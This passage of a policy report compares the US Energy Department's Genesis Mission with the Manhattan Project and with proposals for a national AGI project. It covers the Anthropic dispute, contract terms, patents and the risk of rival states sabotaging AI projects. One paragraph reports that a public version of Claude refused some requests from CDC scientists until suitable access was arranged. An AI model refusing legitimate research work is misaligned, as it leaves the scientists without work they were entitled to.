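Anthropic did not agree. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth separately announced the designation. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued that the designation applied only to the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. DOE acted on the president's instruction. According to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026), a spokesperson for DOE's nuclear agency said the department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

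NNSA went further than a review. It told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI and sent the company stop-work orders, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Buntz (2026) reported in *Can your lab still use Claude?* that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using Claude, even to summarise papers or debug code. Compliance teams were freezing new deployments and testing alternatives.

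The interruption lasted about a month. On 26 March the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued a preliminary injunction that restored the position as it was before 27 February. The court found in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the measures appeared "designed to punish Anthropic" for criticising the government in the press. In early April agencies began telling federal workers that they could log back in to Claude (Swift, *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*, 2026). It is unclear whether NNSA restarted all the work it had paused.

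In August the court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and held that DOE's action was unlawful. The judge found that the agencies' decisions were orders carrying out an act of retaliation, not "internal IT housekeeping" as the government had described them. The ruling does not require DOE to use Claude or prevent it from ending its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

The Pentagon's designation is less settled legally. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026). The dispute did not end Anthropic's part in the Genesis Mission. DOE left the company off its partner list in June, but Anthropic and other companies pledged support to the consortium in October, two weeks after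 the ruling.

The standard reply to worries about dependence is that DOE has several suppliers. Hegseth made the same point about the Pentagon, telling Anthropic that his department had "many other vendors to choose from". The court record gives this some support. One of Anthropic's partners, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. A laboratory could probably do the same for general tasks such as writing code or searching the literature, but work tied to a particular model, such as NNSA's classifier for Claude, is much harder to move.

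Suppliers can also limit research without withdrawing. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some requests from the agency's scientists. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to provide suitable access, and the court found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied with the result. A biology team at a DOE laboratory could have the same problem if it used a model whose safeguards were designed for the public.

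Replacing a supercomputer takes longer than replacing a model. Oak Ridge's new machines use AMD chips and Argonne's use NVIDIA chips, so the department as a whole does not depend on one manufacturer. Individual research teams are more dependent on a single manufacturer, because software written for one company's chips often needs substantial changes to run well on another's.

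## How it compares with the Manhattan Project and with proposals for an AI version

The Manhattan Project also relied largely on contracts. Private companies built and operated its main plants, and universities ran its laboratories. But the government got far more from those contracts than it gets from its agreements with AI companies.

### How the wartime project used contractors

By late 1942 the army needed a company to produce plutonium on an industrial scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted the chemical company DuPont. DuPont was wary because critics had accused it of profiteering in the First World War. It agreed to work for its actual costs plus one dollar, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. It also offered the government all patents from the work and promised to leave the bomb business after the war.

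DuPont began work at Hanford, in Washington State, under an informal letter of agreement. A fuller memorandum followed about nine months later, in September 1943, according to the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*. The government owned the whole plant, which comprised three reactors, a uranium fuel factory and two large chemical works. The letter may have been no more detailed than a Genesis memorandum of understanding, but DuPont started building under it at government expense.

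In 1943, the University of California agreed to manage Los Alamos, where scientists designed the atomic bomb. The university still helps run the laboratory, according to its *UC National Laboratories*. Contractors now run nearly all of DOE's laboratories in a similar way.

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or more than $30 billion in today's prices, and research took only a small part of it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that around 80% went to Hanford and Oak Ridge, which made the nuclear material, and 4% to Los Alamos. Congressional leaders helped hide the money in War Department appropriations, so most members of Congress did not know what they were funding, according to an essay from CAFE, a news site on law and politics.

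In the summer of 1942 President Roosevelt ordered officials to control the project through patents as far as possible, according to an official history by the Manhattan District (1946), the army organisation in charge of the work. At the time, many contracts let contractors keep title to their inventions and gave the government a licence for defence purposes. Officials renegotiated those contracts and backdated the changes, so that a government contracting officer decided who owned each invention. By the end of 1946 the project's patent office was administering 2,424 contracts and subcontracts and had recorded about 5,600 inventions.

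Even so, control was incomplete. Some industrial contractors kept the sole licence to use their inventions outside atomic energy. Companies that supplied only their standard products did not have to hand over patents. General Electric at first insisted on keeping title to any invention unimportant to the project, while at Hanford DuPont refused to hold any patent rights. The Manhattan District accepted such compromises because its main purpose was to get a working result as quickly as possible.

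The sample agreement for Genesis award winners most resembles the contracts that Roosevelt's order replaced, because the winner keeps title and the government gets a free licence.

Officials also divided information so that each group, including the patent lawyers, saw only what its work required. The Commissioner of Patents could forbid inventors to disclose the contents of their applications, whether or not they worked for the project.

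### Proposals for an AI Manhattan Project

A year before the Genesis order, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a much closer copy of the Manhattan Project. The first key recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. The commission defined AGI as AI that equals or exceeds people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

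The commissioners recommended that Congress give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding, for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also recommended that the defence secretary give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of two priority levels for defence orders. Suppliers must generally accept DX-rated orders and fill them before others, so a chipmaker could have to supply the AGI programme before its commercial customers.

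This programme would therefore also work by contract. Unlike Genesis, it would have a single goal, funding for several years at a time and a legal claim on scarce supplies. The recommendation leaves open who would own the AGI and whether the companies could sell it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a more complete government takeover in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they would be constantly monitored and have less freedom to leave.

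He did not think this required literal nationalisation. The labs might work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with the government and the cloud companies. He expected private companies to develop civilian uses once the initial danger had passed, as Boeing did when it used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

Aschenbrenner said he was mainly predicting a government project, but he also argued for one. He wrote that a start-up could not protect its models from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what would be the most powerful military weapon in the world. He admitted that he was not confident a government project would handle the safety problems competently. As of December 2026, the labs have not merged and Congress has not approved anything close to trillions of dollars, but the period his prediction covers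 has not ended.

Others want public ownership for reasons unrelated to war. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argued for it in August 2026 in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They wrote that if the two companies fail financially, the government should split each in two. One part would develop models and products like a national laboratory. The other would run the computers like a public water or electricity utility, with local or regional ownership and regulated rates. They rejected AGI as a goal and wanted the most important models to be open and answerable to the public.

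Waiting for a collapse would spare taxpayers from buying the companies at their current valuations, but the harder problem is keeping the staff. Schneier and Sanders would bring salaries into line with the civil service and let dissatisfied employees leave, so the government could acquire a company and then lose the people who made it valuable. The national laboratories are also an awkward model for direct public management, since contractors employ most of their staff.

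A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced in June 2026 would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the biggest AI companies, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The government would own half of each company without running it or directing its daily research. A seven-member commission would use the voting shares to block decisions it considered harmful. The bill illustrates the point in The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies.

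### Whether rivals would sabotage it

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang objected in 2025 that an attempt by one state to dominate advanced AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage it. A rival that feared a decisive loss of power would have a strong reason to act, and AI projects are relatively easy to disrupt. The rival could begin with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. They named this stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, rivals would attack a crash programme for AGI and stop it.

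The stand-off might not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better security and surveillance could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks infeasible. Deterrence would then depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which would be dangerously unstable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes one alternative, a partnership between companies and a US-led group of allied governments. Other countries might find this less threatening than a purely national project, but it would be harder to secure.

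The sabotage objection applies only weakly to Genesis. The order doesn't set a goal of building AGI, and much of the research is meant to be published. A rival that destroyed a laboratory's model of the electricity grid would gain little and risk a war. The companies' own data centres are more plausible targets, but that would be true even without Genesis.

Parts of the programme could still alarm another government. NNSA wants to design and certify nuclear weapon components faster, and DOE's standard research agreement mentions "self-improving AI models". The department also often calls ordinary AI "Super Intelligence", which a foreign analyst could take literally.

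### The arrangements side by side

| | Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission | Commission's proposal | Aschenbrenner's prediction | Schneier and Sanders's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Atomic bomb | Faster research on 33 challenges | AGI | Superintelligence for national defence | Useful AI as a public good |
| Ownership of models and plants | Government owned the main plants and many patents | Companies keep their general models; terms for computers vary | Unspecified | Possibly a joint venture | Public |
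| Authority over companies' own research | Strong in atomic work, limited elsewhere | None | Priority for government orders | Effective government control | Full, after takeover |
| Secrecy | Very high | Mostly open, with classified weapons work | Unspecified | Very high | Low |
| Exclusivity | One national project | Competing suppliers with many other customers | Several companies | One merged project | Two companies become agencies; others may remain |
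| Money | About $2 billion at the time | Over $5 billion in announced federal money, much of it probably not new, plus company services | Multiyear funding, no sum given | Trillions | Public funds and user charges |
| Ease of exit | Contractor could leave, but the plant stayed | Easy for companies | Suppliers must generally fill priority orders | Hard for staff | Staff could leave |

The Manhattan Project's goal was narrow enough that one test could show whether it had worked. AGI would be harder to recognise, because the commissioners' definition covers every cognitive task. Genesis would need a separate measure of success for each of its challenges.

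Ownership matters most when a supplier leaves. The government owned Hanford, and the reactors kept running after General Electric took over from DuPont in 1946. DuPont did not receive its one-dollar fee until 1950, according to Time's *how to make a buck*. If a frontier AI company left Genesis, it would normally take its model with it.

The government may also have powers over AI companies beyond those used in the Genesis order. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that a president could use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept contracts. By also controlling the supply of essential goods, the president might in effect ban the largest training runs outside a government project. Hegseth's threat to use the act against Anthropic shows that officials are willing to consider using at least some of these powers.

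The best argument for secrecy is that anyone who steals a model's weights has the whole model. Genesis does little to reduce that risk. But hundreds of institutions could not easily share data and models under the Manhattan Project's secrecy rules, and those rules did not keep Soviet spies out of Los Alamos.

The government was DuPont's only customer for plutonium. AI companies sell the same models to the public, so DOE benefits from development that other customers have paid for, but it is a minor customer with little influence over what the companies develop next. Aschenbrenner's proposed merger would give the government that influence but would end the competition that now lets DOE switch suppliers.

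Much of the difference in control comes from who pays. Daniel Poneman, a former deputy energy secretary, argued in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024) that the Manhattan Project analogy fails because the main actors, the intellectual property and the investment in AI are all private. The Institute for Progress (IFP) puts industry's investment in new AI data centres at more than $100 billion and suggests that the government might do better to coordinate and reduce risks than to lead alone. Those data centres are the nearest equivalent of Hanford and Oak Ridge, the expensive part of the Manhattan Project, which the government owned because it paid for them.

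### How well the analogy holds

The administration bases its comparison with the Manhattan Project on urgency and ambition. It argues that the United States is in a race for technological dominance and needs a national effort to win it, as it did in the Second World War. Officials have also compared the two projects in scale, according to McKenzie's *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (2025). On the day of the order, the White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) named the Apollo programme as the inspiration instead.

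The Genesis Mission's aim of doubling research productivity is ambitious. Its claim of urgency is weaker, since the order came without new money. The mission would be far smaller than the Manhattan Project even if all $5 billion of the announced federal money were new.

Apollo is a closer match than the Manhattan Project in some respects, since it was a public, peacetime programme that relied on contractors. But it too had one clear goal, and Congress authorised it openly and repeatedly. CAFE's essay argues that an initiative as large as Genesis claims to be should also have gone to Congress for approval.

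A defender of Genesis could reply that the Manhattan Project also started small and that Genesis could grow in the same way. Aschenbrenner notes that Fermi waited months for an early grant of $6,000. The first research contracts, with Columbia University, gave the government only licences to the resulting inventions. However, officials in 1942 could rewrite contracts in the government's favour because the country was at war and the government was funding the work. DOE would have much less leverage if it tried to reopen its agreements with OpenAI or Google.

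Zhang Zhipeng rejected the analogy in *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, a 2025 article in the South China Morning Post. He argued that the wartime government owned "the engine of innovation", while Washington is now "a mere tenant", buying services like any other customer without controlling or understanding them.

This is largely right about frontier models and literally true of Lux, the supercomputer that Oak Ridge leases. But Zhang Zhipeng overstates the contrast when he writes that the wartime state hired the scientists, because contractors such as the University of California employed many of them. DOE is also more than a customer, because it contributes its own data and expertise.

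Li Yan, who directs a technology institute at a Chinese state-backed think tank, objects to the analogy on technical grounds. In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li (2025) argues that the bomb was a single breakthrough that a government could reach by concentrating resources, whereas AI advances through constant changes in data, algorithms and computing across many countries. Chinese developers made progress despite limits on their access to chips. Li concludes that a central platform cannot control the whole course of AI discovery. This argument is stronger against a programme to monopolise AGI than against Genesis, which leaves the companies free to do their own research.

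IFP makes a more practical criticism, that Genesis had 26 goals while the Manhattan Project had one. The wartime project pursued several methods at once, including rival ways of enriching uranium, but all served the same weapon. IFP advised DOE to choose a handful of challenges with measurable results. One existing challenge comes close, with targets to halve the time it takes to deliver nuclear reactors and cut their operating costs by more than half. IFP also recognized that DOE might resist because laboratories and members of Congress would fight to keep their own projects, and DOE has since lengthened the list.

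CSIS looks to a different precedent, the 1945 plan for peacetime American science by Vannevar Bush, the engineer who led the government's wartime research office. The plan relied on universities, industrial laboratories and decentralised funding, which CSIS contrasts with centralised command. Genesis is closer to Bush's plan than to the Manhattan Project, because most of its research teams work under universities, laboratories and companies that chose to apply.

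Bush considered the decentralised model unsuitable for some work. He backed the effort to control the bomb project through patents, and his office held the government's rights to the inventions. According to CSIS, he had two advantages that Genesis lacks: a war that overcame institutional resistance, and the chance to build new institutions instead of reforming old ones.
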